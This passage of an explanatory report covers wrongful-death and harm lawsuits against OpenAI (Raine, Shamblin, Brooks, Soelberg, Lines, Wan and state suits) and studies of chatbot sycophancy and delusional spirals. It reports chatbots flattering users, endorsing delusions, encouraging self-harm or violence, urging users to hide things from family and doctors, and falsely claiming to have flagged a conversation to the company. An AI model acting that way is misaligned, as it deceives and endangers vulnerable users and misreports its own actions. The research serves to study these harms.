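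In its public statement *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says the complaint quoted selective portions of the chats that needed more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December, it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts sealed. Until a court examines the full record, outsiders can compare only the portions each side has selected.

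### The seven lawsuits of November 2025

The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project brought the November lawsuits in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Four concern people who died: Zane Shamblin, 23, from Texas; Joshua Enneking, 26, from Florida; Joe Ceccanti, 48, from Oregon; and Amaurie Lacey, 17, from Georgia. The other three were brought by survivors, including Allan Brooks, who say they experienced delusions or other mental health crises. Six of the seven users were adults, so age limits alone would not have prevented most of the alleged harm.

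Shamblin began using ChatGPT in October 2023 for difficult university assignments. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that supports the plaintiffs' cause, says in its account of the lawsuit that ChatGPT's replies became more emotional after OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024. ChatGPT wrote to him in lower case and called him by nicknames. On the night he died, he described his plan to kill himself, and ChatGPT mostly replied casually and mentioned a suicide hotline only a few times. It allegedly wrote affectionate farewells, ending with "you did good".

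The allegation is striking because, in this account, Shamblin had told ChatGPT what he intended to do. A chatbot built to continue a conversation in the user's tone might well write a tender goodbye to someone who seemed to be saying one, but a friend would have tried to stop him. The published messages are excerpts from a much longer conversation, and they can't show how he read ChatGPT's replies or whether he had already made up his mind.

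According to Information Age, an Australian technology publication, Enneking's mother alleges that he asked ChatGPT what would make it report his suicide plan to the authorities, that it answered "imminent plans with specifics", and that he then spent hours supplying them. If this is accurate, ChatGPT failed him in a different way, by giving him a false idea of how the company's safeguards worked. He may have hoped that someone would intervene.

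Ceccanti's widow alleges that ChatGPT validated his increasingly strange beliefs about the cosmos. He stopped using it after she pleaded with him. He then had a breakdown and received psychiatric care, but went back to ChatGPT afterward. He died on 7 August 2025, more than three months after OpenAI withdrew the April update. Lacey, the only minor in the group, allegedly told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and was repeatedly assured that it was "still here" for him.

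OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. It also said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations and guide people toward real-world support.

All seven complaints contain the claim that the tragedy "was not a glitch or an unforeseen edge case", a phrase that also appears in the Raine complaint. They also allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early and designed it to make people depend on it through memory, humanlike language, sycophancy and constant availability. These similarities are weak evidence of a common cause, because the same lawyers wrote the complaints and had reason to choose clients whose experiences fitted the argument.

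The Raine complaint gives the most detailed account of GPT-4o's launch. The family alleges that Altman moved the release forward to 13 May 2024 after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May. They also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. According to the complaint, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, resigned the day after the launch, and Jan Leike, who helped lead a safety team, followed within days. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

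The resignations are on the public record, but they do not prove that a longer review would have found the problem. As the April 2025 update showed, none of the tests that could block an OpenAI launch measured sycophancy, so more weeks of the same tests might have produced the same result. The families have a stronger argument if they can show that staff had asked for tests of long, emotional conversations and that the early launch prevented those tests.

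Several of the users had started with an older model, which allows a rough comparison. Shamblin, Enneking and Jacob Irwin, one of the survivors, all began in 2023, and the Center for Humane Technology writes that ChatGPT began to engage with the victims in a new way in May 2024. Private lives alone would not easily explain a change in several unrelated people at the same time. To test this, an expert would have to compare each person's conversations before and after May 2024, and do the same for similar users who came to no harm.

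### What the families must prove

The families rely mainly on product-liability law, which courts developed for physical goods such as cars and medicines. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the cases as applying traditional theories to a new technology. For these claims to succeed, a court must accept that ChatGPT is a product rather than a service or a form of speech.

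| Claim | What the family must show about OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Design defect (consumer expectations) | ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use |
| Design defect (risk and benefit) | The design's dangers outweigh its benefits |
| Failure to warn | OpenAI gave no adequate warning of a danger that it knew or could have known about |
| Negligence | OpenAI did not take reasonable care |
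| Negligence per se | OpenAI broke a law meant to prevent this kind of harm |

The two design-defect claims come under strict liability, so the family does not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. The consumer-expectations test favours the Raines, because few parents would expect a homework aid to advise their son against talking to his mother. The result of the risk-benefit test depends on what the court weighs. OpenAI would emphasise the large benefits of ChatGPT as a whole to hundreds of millions of people. The families want the court to weigh particular features, and the benefits of agreeing with a suicide plan are much harder to identify.

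Four of the first eight cases include claims of negligence per se, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In the motion published there, the plaintiffs' lawyers cite California's laws on assisting suicide and involuntary manslaughter. The assisted-suicide law requires deliberate help or encouragement, a requirement that is difficult to apply when no employee wrote or saw the messages.

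Every claim also requires causation, so the Raines must show that the defect was a "substantial factor" in Adam's death. In California, a substantial factor must have contributed more than trivially, but it need not have been the only cause. The defect generally does not qualify if Adam would have died in the same way without it.

Causation is unusually hard to prove in a suicide. Suicide usually has several causes, some of which go back years, as OpenAI says they did in Adam's case. American courts have also often treated suicide as a person's own deliberate act, for which no one else is responsible. They make exceptions, for example when the defendant had a special duty to protect the person or when the defendant's wrongdoing drove the person to lose control. Courts have not settled how far those exceptions extend to a company that runs a chatbot. The transcripts record what Adam read and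 wrote, but they cannot show what he would have done without ChatGPT.

The strength of the causal argument depends on which failure the family blames. If they blame the information about methods, OpenAI can say that he found the same information elsewhere. That reply does not work for the advice to keep things from his mother, because a website about suicide had no information about her and could not have answered him at that moment. But the family would then have to show that he would probably have told her, and that she could have kept him safe. He had already tried once to make her notice, which suggests that he wanted her help.

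Evidence of earlier suicidal thoughts makes it less certain that ChatGPT caused his death, but it can also help the family, because it means that he was the kind of user for whom OpenAI says it built its safeguards. A company that knows some of its users are vulnerable has more reason to test how its product treats them.

### The California proceeding and the suits by states

Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted a request on 3 February 2026 to coordinate the cases as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (*Order Re*, 2026). The request covered the seven November suits and *Raine*, and the order added four others, making twelve. Coordination puts related cases before one judge to avoid repeated work and contradictory rulings, but each family keeps its own claim.

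OpenAI supported the request to coordinate the cases. Matthew Raine opposed it, as did First County Bank, whose case arises from the killing of a woman by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg. The order does not give their reasons, but coordination can delay a family whose case is further ahead than the others. The judge paused all twelve cases until a coordinating judge took over. During the pause, neither side could file motions to force the other to hand over evidence, and OpenAI could not ask the court to throw out the complaints. The order dealt only with procedure and did not decide any of the claims.

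In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published on 27 February, OpenAI said that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more cases. It asked the public to reserve judgment, saying that initial filings often leave out many of the circumstances. In June, Kristie Carrier sued over the death of Alice Carrier. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists the same claims as the Raines' complaint, from design defect to wrongful death.

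The case of 15-year-old Mathias Habib reached the court on 14 October 2026. His lawyers say that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, ChatGPT led him over three months, without prompting, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom. The lawyers expect the case to join the coordinated proceeding.

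If a court accepted that account, OpenAI would find it harder to attribute the death to problems that came before ChatGPT. But the description comes from the lawyers' press release, and a teenager can hide despair from his family and the police. The alleged failure would also differ from most of the others, because a chatbot that introduces a boy to a bleak philosophy is persuading him rather than agreeing with him, although agreement may have strengthened the idea once he took it up.

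State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed first, in June 2026, and eight more states filed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The Associated Press's *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) reported that they accuse the company of violating consumer protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults. The alleged harms include giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to kill themselves.

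The eight states mainly claim that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app. The states also present the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged and dependent. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to a single argument than to independent assessments by each state.

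A state that sues for deception avoids part of the families' problem with causation, because it generally has to show that the company's statements were misleading, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. But this means a state could win without establishing anything about sycophancy and suicide. The suits also make claims well outside this subject, about children's data, tax advice and AI agents that commit computer crimes.

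Some other lawsuits allege that ChatGPT gave practical help with violence against other people. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT failed to recognise the threat in the accused gunman's messages. James Gates alleges that it helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors dropped the criminal charges against her in April 2026 for lack of evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The main failure in these cases is helping a dangerous user or missing a threat, and refusing the request would prevent it even if the chatbot remained just as flattering. Soelberg's case is closer to the suicides because ChatGPT allegedly strengthened his delusions.

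Hindustan Times' November 2026 overview mentions no verdict, settlement or trial date in the suicide cases against OpenAI. In the *Garcia* case against Character.AI, the judge let most claims proceed and rejected the company's free-speech argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Her ruling, from a federal court in Florida, does not bind the California court.

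## Chatbots that joined in delusions

Survivors brought three of the seven lawsuits that OpenAI faced in November 2025. One of them, Allan Brooks, says that ChatGPT drew him into a three-week delusion. He let journalists and a former OpenAI researcher read the conversation, so his case is unusually well documented.

### Allan Brooks

In May 2025, Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from the outskirts of Toronto, talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, which reprints a New York Times report. He had no history of mental illness, but he came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. Fortune (2025) reported that the conversation ran to more than a million words and that ChatGPT also led him to believe the world's technological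 infrastructure was in imminent danger.

According to Futurism, Brooks asked ChatGPT to help him name the theory. They settled on "chronoarithmics", which ChatGPT praised for its "strong, clear identity" before offering to start on the core principles. Brooks asked for an honest opinion more than 50 times. When he asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional, ChatGPT replied, "Not even remotely crazy."

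A cautious person might well ask for honesty that often, but every answer came from the same chatbot. *“AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户* (Nolan, 2025), an article on Fortune's Chinese site, reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, studied the chat history and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and wrongly told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. A user who thinks the company is watching may take its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

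Brooks began to doubt ChatGPT's claims when no one responded to him. He then took them to Gemini, which eventually told him they were not possible, according to the American public radio station WAER (2026). (Six months earlier, Gemini had told the Michigan student to die.) When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it said that none of it was real. He said he had felt deep shame and had suicidal thoughts, and he is now in therapy. Another user, James, still believed he had to rescue his own chatbot when he began reading the New York Times article about Brooks. A few paragraphs in, he recognised his own situation.

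When Hill and Freedman (2025) asked OpenAI about the conversation, a spokeswoman said the company was "focused on getting scenarios like role play right" and was improving its models with the help of mental health experts. Role play is a poor description of the conversation, because the man kept asking whether any of it was true. The three-week conversation also began after OpenAI had withdrawn the agreeable update of April 2025, so restoring the earlier model had not removed the problem.

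### Stein-Erik Soelberg and Michael Lines

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology marketing executive, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at her home in Greenwich, Connecticut. He believed she was spying on him and trying to poison him. He called ChatGPT "Bobby", considered it his best friend and expected to be reunited with it after death.

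Soelberg posted many of the conversations online. When he suggested that new packaging on a vodka bottle meant someone was trying to poison him, ChatGPT reportedly wrote that this fitted a "covert, plausible-deniability style kill attempt". It accepted his claim that his mother had put drugs through his car's air vents, and reportedly prompted him to test whether she was a spy. It also assured him that his risk of delusion was "near zero".

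Some of these replies went beyond agreeing with Soelberg and gave him supposed new evidence for his suspicions. When he asked ChatGPT to search a receipt from a Chinese restaurant for hidden messages, it reported symbols connected to his mother and a demon. Adams was not part of the conversation and could not answer the accusations.

First County Bank, the executor of her estate, sued OpenAI in December 2025. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of Soelberg's delusional thinking and built it into a universe of conspiracies with him at the centre. The bank will have to address his history of alcoholism, suicide threats and suicide attempts, described in police reports since late 2018. The public chats are also only those Soelberg chose to post. They show that ChatGPT endorsed his suspicions, but not whether he would have killed his mother without that endorsement.

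Michael Lines, a 34-year-old powerlifter from California, has bipolar disorder, which can cause episodes of mania. He sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 July 2026, according to *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions, led to self-harm*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He says he repeatedly told GPT-4o in 2025 that he was taking medication for the disorder. He alleges that the chatbot accepted his claim to be Jesus Christ and later presented itself as divine too, turning a manic episode into a delusion that lasted weeks.

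When he wrote about ending his life, ChatGPT allegedly answered, "This is your moment to step out, to detach, and to let go". He attempted suicide and survived because police found him. OpenAI said it was reviewing the filing and described ChatGPT's training much as it had after the November lawsuits.

OpenAI can argue that Lines's bipolar disorder explains the episode, since people with the illness can become manic without a chatbot. But if he mentioned his condition several times in the conversation, the company would find it hard to say that it could not have known. A chatbot cannot diagnose mania, but it could respond more cautiously to a claim of divinity after a user has mentioned medication for bipolar disorder.

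He wants the court to make OpenAI end conversations about self-harm automatically. That rule might have interrupted the last exchange, but it would not have applied in the earlier weeks, when ChatGPT allegedly agreed that he was Jesus. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse requests that could "meaningfully enable violence", and to notify the police when a conversation suggests an imminent and credible risk to others. A rule about threats to other people would have a similar gap in Soelberg's case, because he described himself as the victim in the reported messages.

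### What 19 users' chat logs contain

In March 2026, Moore and colleagues published the first detailed study of many such conversations, using 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by AI, and Brooks helped make the connections. The researchers left out logs that were hard to read, not in English or without signs of delusion.

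The logs contain 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067. One user's conversations span 583 days and contain 121,415 messages, almost a third of the total. Of the messages whose model the researchers could identify, 81% involved GPT-4o and about 12% involved its successor, GPT-5. Nine of the 19 users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ones about faster-than-light travel, and nine discussed whether the AI was sentient. One user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs and that its employees had to die. This user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

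The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote, covering sycophancy, delusional content, relationships, mental health and harm. Almost 400,000 messages were too many to label by hand, so the researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It read each message together with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted from 0 to 10. The researchers applied most codes at a score of 7 or higher, but required a 9 for the codes about harm and a few others.

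To check Gemini's labels, the researchers took 20 messages for each code, ten that Gemini had marked as matching and ten chosen at random. Three researchers judged each message without seeing Gemini's label. Gemini agreed with the majority on 77.9% of the 560 messages. Corrected for chance, that agreement was 0.57, where 1 is perfect. The researchers' agreement with one another was only slightly higher, at 0.61.

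Gemini missed only eight of the 191 messages that the raters thought fitted a code, but it wrongly labelled 116 others. The reliability of the labels also varies greatly. The second column below is an average across users, so the person with 121,415 messages doesn't dominate it.

| What the chatbot's message did | Share of chatbot messages | Gemini's labels that raters upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
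| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Restated what the user had written | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
| Encouraged or enabled violence | 0.1% | 3 of 10 |

The study gives two figures for the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic, more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Its table of codes doesn't settle which is right, because it has no total for sycophancy and the separate figures can't be added, since one message can carry several codes. Praise alone accounts for 65%, so the total must be at least that high. The 70% figure is safer because it accompanies the chart of the totals and Moore and colleagues repeat it in their summary.

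Neither figure is a rate of harmful agreement. The sycophancy codes include telling users that they are on the right track and restating their words to show understanding, which good teachers and therapists also do. The 29.4% for endorsing a delusion is closer to a measure of sycophantic validation. Users endorsed delusions in 15.5% of their own messages, so the chatbots' rate was almost twice as high. Part of the gap may come from the chatbots' longer replies, which have more room for a false claim.

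#### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Two of the researchers read every user message that Gemini had marked as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 marked suicidal and 82 of the 133 marked violent. They then looked at what the chatbot wrote within the next three messages.

After the 69 suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's pain in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9% of cases, about seven, it encouraged or enabled self-harm. Acknowledging pain can help a suicidal person. It is more worrying that more than four in ten messages received no discouragement or referral soon afterwards.

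The replies to the 82 violent messages were worse. According to a chart caption in the study, the chatbot encouraged or enabled violence in 33.3% of cases and discouraged it in 16.7%. The main text gives 17% as the rate of encouraging or enabling violence, but that is almost certainly the discouragement rate put there by mistake, because the introduction and the summary both support a third. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and he wanted to kill its employees. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then, if he still wanted to burn them, "do it with her beside you".

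A third is probably still too high. The raters upheld only three of the ten labels for encouraging violence that they checked, and applying that proportion would reduce a third to about a tenth. The labels may be more accurate right after an explicit threat, so the true share could be anywhere between a tenth and a third. The labels for discouraging violence were equally unreliable. Only two users sent five or more violent messages and only three sent five or more suicidal ones, so the percentages describe how chatbots answered a few people in repeated crises.

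#### Affection and longer conversations

Fifteen of the 19 users sent the chatbot at least five romantic messages. After a user sent a romantic message, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

Moore and colleagues also estimated how many messages remained after each kind of message, adjusting for how far through the conversation it came. The rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long after a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot as after other messages at the same point. It tended to be more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

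The researchers could not test whether affection kept people talking. Someone who is in love with a chatbot will write more to it whether or not it answers warmly, and the calculation did not account for differences between users' habits. Moore and colleagues still recommend that general-purpose chatbots not claim to be sentient or express romantic or platonic attachment. One participant at first used a chatbot to write fiction, then came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. The rule would restrict some harmless stories, although a company could still allow characters in a story to love each other.

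#### What a self-selected sample cannot show

The participants volunteered, and the researchers kept only the 19 logs that showed signs of delusion. The study therefore cannot show how often chatbots lead to delusions, even among heavy users.

The study also cannot show which chatbot behaviour contributed to the delusions, because it has no comparison group. If chatbots also praised unharmed users in 65% of messages, praise alone would not explain the delusions. The sample probably misses many people who still believe what a chatbot told them, since they have little reason to join a support group for people misled by chatbots. The logs contain no diagnoses and often cover only part of a person's chatbot use.

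Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who said they had experienced such spirals. Moore and colleagues report that they interviewed many of the same participants and that the accounts matched the logs. This match makes the logs more credible, but the interviews add few new people to the evidence. The 19 logs show that chatbots endorsed delusions thousands of times in real conversations, which press reports could only suggest from excerpts.

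### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

Even a sensible person could be talked into such beliefs. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that he has discovered something important in mathematics. He asks a chatbot, which agrees. He assumes that agreement is three times as likely if his idea is true as if it is false.

Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs, he should multiply his odds by three after each agreeing reply. His odds start at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. They rise to 3 to 9 (25%) after the first reply, 9 to 9 (50%) after the second and 27 to 9 (75%) after the third. Without making any arithmetic error, he has gone from doubting the idea to thinking it probable in three replies.

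He should have used a factor of one instead of three, because a chatbot that always agrees would agree just as readily if the idea were false. Its replies are no evidence either way, so he should still put the chance at 10%. Asking again does not help, because the new answer has the same bias. Likewise, if ChatGPT was going to reassure Brooks whatever the truth was, asking it to be honest more than 50 times gave him no more evidence than asking once.

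*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer simulation to study this problem. The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning she updates her beliefs exactly as Bayes' theorem requires. She wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe, and starts out 50% sure that it is. In each round, she states an opinion chosen according to her current belief, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.

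The chatbot then privately learns two facts, such as the day's headlines. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it. An impartial chatbot mentions one of them at random. A sycophantic chatbot mentions whatever would most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to invent it. The simulated chatbot replies sycophantically with a set probability and impartially otherwise, and the researchers varied that probability from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. To show that the range is realistic, they cite measurements that found sycophancy rates between 50% and 70% in leading models.

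The user trusts the chatbot to be impartial, so each reply changes her odds by a factor of 1.5 (60% divided by 40%). Starting from even odds, she needs 12 more replies in one direction than in the other to become 99% sure. The researchers called a conversation a catastrophic delusional spiral if she became at least 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy.

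With an impartial chatbot, a user becomes sure of the wrong answer only through an unlucky run of misleading facts, and the chance of this is less than 1%. With a fully sycophantic chatbot, users became sure of the wrong answer in half of the conversations. That chatbot favors neither answer and only reinforces what the user says, so small early differences grow until she is sure of one answer or the other. Even at 10% sycophancy, these spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

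The researchers also tested a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It produced spirals too, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot. In the simulation, agreement therefore did more damage than false statements alone, because the sycophantic chatbot selected each false statement to match the user's opinion.

#### Two remedies

Chandra and colleagues first tried a chatbot that could mention only true facts. This reduced spirals but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose which fact to mention. When the user states the false opinion, at least one of the two facts available to the chatbot supports it 64% of the time (100% minus 60% of 60%). An impartial chatbot would give the user a supporting fact only 40% of the time. A user who worries about vaccines could therefore read a series of accurate reports of allergic reactions and never hear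 about the studies that found no wider danger.

The second remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. She then tried to work out how often it was, while also judging the claim itself. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when the sycophancy rate was between 10% and 50%. They became less common at rates of 60% and above. The user notices when a chatbot nearly always agrees and stops learning from it, but one that agrees only some of the time still seems informative.

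| Chatbot | User | Spirals compared with an impartial chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| May invent facts | Trusts it | More common at every level of sycophancy, up to 50% of conversations |
| Mentions only true facts | Trusts it | Fewer than above, but more common from 10% sycophancy |
| May invent facts | Suspects sycophancy | Much rarer, but more common from 10% to 50% sycophancy |
| Mentions only true facts | Suspects sycophancy | Rarer than for a trusting user, but more common from 20% sycophancy |

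Surprisingly, combining the remedies by pairing the suspicious user with the truthful chatbot caused more spirals than pairing her with the one that could invent facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truths make flattery harder for her to notice. A company that removed a chatbot's false statements but still trained it to please users could therefore make the remaining bias harder to detect.

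Chandra and colleagues note that Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant whom a chatbot had convinced that he was trapped in a false universe, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral. The simulation gives one reason why suspicion may not be enough to stop a spiral. Ordinary people may also have reasons that an ideal reasoner lacks, such as enjoying the idea or having told their friends about it.

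The word "cause" in the study's title applies to the simulation, where the researchers could change sycophancy and keep everything else the same. The model also differs from real life in important ways. Its user has only one source of information, whereas Brooks escaped by consulting another. She starts undecided, but most people would at first strongly doubt that they had discovered a levitation beam. The researchers found that a stronger initial belief in the truth makes spirals rarer, although sycophancy still makes them more common.

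The model also doesn't fully capture what psychiatrists mean by a delusion. A delusion persists despite contrary evidence, but a Bayesian user would always give up a false belief if she received enough reliable evidence against it. The model explains how a reasonable person could become almost certain of something false, but not why someone would go on believing it after the evidence had changed, or why such people stop sleeping or cut themselves off from their families.

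### Cause, aggravation or content

Psychiatrists and researchers disagree about whether chatbots cause psychosis, worsen it in people who are already vulnerable, or only supply the subject of delusions that would have developed anyway. If chatbots cause psychosis, some people who became ill would have stayed well without them. If chatbots worsen it, the same people would have become ill without them, but less severely or for a shorter time. If chatbots only supply the subject, the number and severity of cases would not change, and patients would talk about sentient AI where earlier patients talked about radio.

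Some historical evidence supports the content view. A 1919 psychoanalytic paper, cited by Moore and colleagues, describes patients with schizophrenia who believed that a machine controlled them, in some accounts through invisible wires attached to the bed. McGill University points out that people with psychosis have also claimed to hear personal messages in films and novels. This is not taken as evidence that novels cause psychosis.

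Joseph Pierre and colleagues (2025) published a case report about one patient with new-onset psychosis associated with chatbot use. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, cite the report for the possibility that a chatbot's replies have little or no effect and the user's delusions would have developed in much the same way without them. Although the psychosis was new, one case cannot show whether the chatbot caused it, because a first episode may begin during a period of heavy chatbot use by coincidence.

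Soelberg might have seen hidden messages on television, but the chatbot also examined his restaurant receipt, agreed with him about his mother and told him that he was probably sane. Film and television could not have done that, so the comparison with earlier technology is less reassuring, although this does not prove that the chatbot's replies changed what he did.

The view that chatbots worsen an illness fits the most known cases, including those of Lines, who had a diagnosis, and Soelberg, who had a long history of crises. It is also the most modest claim, because it only requires that a chatbot add to an existing risk. Hudon and Stip apply the stress-vulnerability model, in which psychosis develops when stress acts on a predisposition. Jared Moore said in Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) that a chatbot's constant enthusiasm can destabilise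 a user who is "primed for delusion".

Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in 2023 that chatbots might trigger delusions. He and two colleagues later looked for evidence in case notes from a large psychiatric service and found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed their mental health, according to Moore and colleagues. The patients were already receiving psychiatric care, so the notes are better evidence that chatbots can worsen an illness than that they can start one.

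Brooks's case is harder to classify. He had no psychiatric history, which suggests that the chatbot caused his false belief rather than aggravating an existing illness, but he abandoned the belief when Gemini contradicted it. By the strict definition, a belief that gives way to contrary evidence is not a delusion. According to *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), Hamilton Morrin and colleagues describe a subclinical zone in which people become preoccupied with ideas they have developed with a chatbot and often feel a sense of discovery. Brooks may belong there, though his distress was real either way. If he does, his case supports the claim that agreement can create intense false beliefs in healthy people, but not the claim that it can make them psychotic.

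#### Who led whom?

Mehta and colleagues tried to address the dispute with data from the same 19 users. They used Gemini to label whether each message endorsed a delusion. They then built a statistical model in which every delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time. In the model, a message from either the user or the chatbot could influence later messages from both.

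The researchers fitted the model with and without the chatbot's influence on the user, and the version without it predicted the conversations significantly worse. The chatbot's messages therefore helped predict what the user would write next, even after allowing for the user's own earlier messages. Statisticians call this Granger causality, but it is a test of prediction and can mislead if something else influences both the user and the chatbot.

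The user's effect on the chatbot was strong but brief, halving within about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, and was the larger of the two after about two turns. The chatbot's effect on itself lasted longest. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional, while what it had written raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by about 50%.

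This is evidence against chatbots only echoing their users, but it does not refute the content view. A chatbot that only supplied a theme to someone already ill would also make that theme more likely to appear in the user's next message. The labels record what people wrote, and the researchers acknowledge that the labels do not measure conviction, distress or clinical condition.

Errors in the labels could also exaggerate the chatbot's influence. Gemini labelled users' messages less accurately than chatbots'. When it missed a delusional message from a user, it might still detect the delusion in a reply that restated the same idea. The reply would then help predict the user's next message because it reflected what the user already believed, even if it had not influenced those beliefs. Mehta and colleagues did not adjust their model for labelling errors.

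Mehta and colleagues say the best test would be an experiment that changed the chatbot's replies and observed the effect on users, but that deliberately prolonging delusions would be unethical. Researchers could safely test the opposite by randomly assigning some users to a chatbot that gently questions implausible claims. Contradicting users may not help, since therapists often find that arguing with a delusion is ineffective, and Mehta and colleagues did not study what happened when chatbots refused or corrected users.

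The chatbot's influence on itself also complicates the usual explanation, sycophancy. A language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, and tends to stay consistent with them. Once ChatGPT had told Brooks that his formula was groundbreaking, that judgement became part of the input for its later replies. Gemini had not taken part in that conversation, which may be one reason it could contradict him.

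If consistency is part of the problem, training a chatbot to flatter less would make the first endorsement of a delusion rarer but might not change how the conversation continues after one. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after it has endorsed a delusion. Later work replayed parts of these logs to other models, all of which endorsed delusions less often than the original chatbots had but still did so sometimes.

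## Chatbots that endorsed dangerous decisions

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer at Amazon in Seattle, died in February 2026 after coming off her epilepsy medication. She was worried about job interviews, and news reports of her case mention neither delusions nor a wish to die. Her parents, Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu, allege that ChatGPT helped her come off the medication without her doctors' approval. They sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 27 October 2026.

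### Bowen Wan's medication

Wan had had epilepsy since she was 14 and took 400 milligrams a day of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug. In November 2025, Amazon told her it was cutting her job. Her employment and her permission to work in the United States would end in February, according to The Hans India's *Parents sue OpenAI, allege ChatGPT urged daughter to stop epilepsy medication* (2026). She feared the drug was affecting her speech and thinking, and in January she asked ChatGPT about taking less.

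ChatGPT first recommended that the 31-year-old woman, who had epilepsy, consult her doctor, according to the entertainment site Bored Panda's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*. Her parents say that GPT-4o then drew up a schedule that took her from the full dose of her medication to nothing in about 25 days. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that it allegedly told her not to mention the reduction at a medical appointment and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed it.

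As the dose fell, Wan described confusion, lost time and sensations like those of her past seizures. The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between her and ChatGPT and found that she had expressed concern about the reduction at least 158 times over 25 days, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026). ChatGPT reportedly told her that her brain was in "low power mode". On 11 February, it told her that a headache was not dangerous and was part of her brain's recovery. She is believed to have died the next day.

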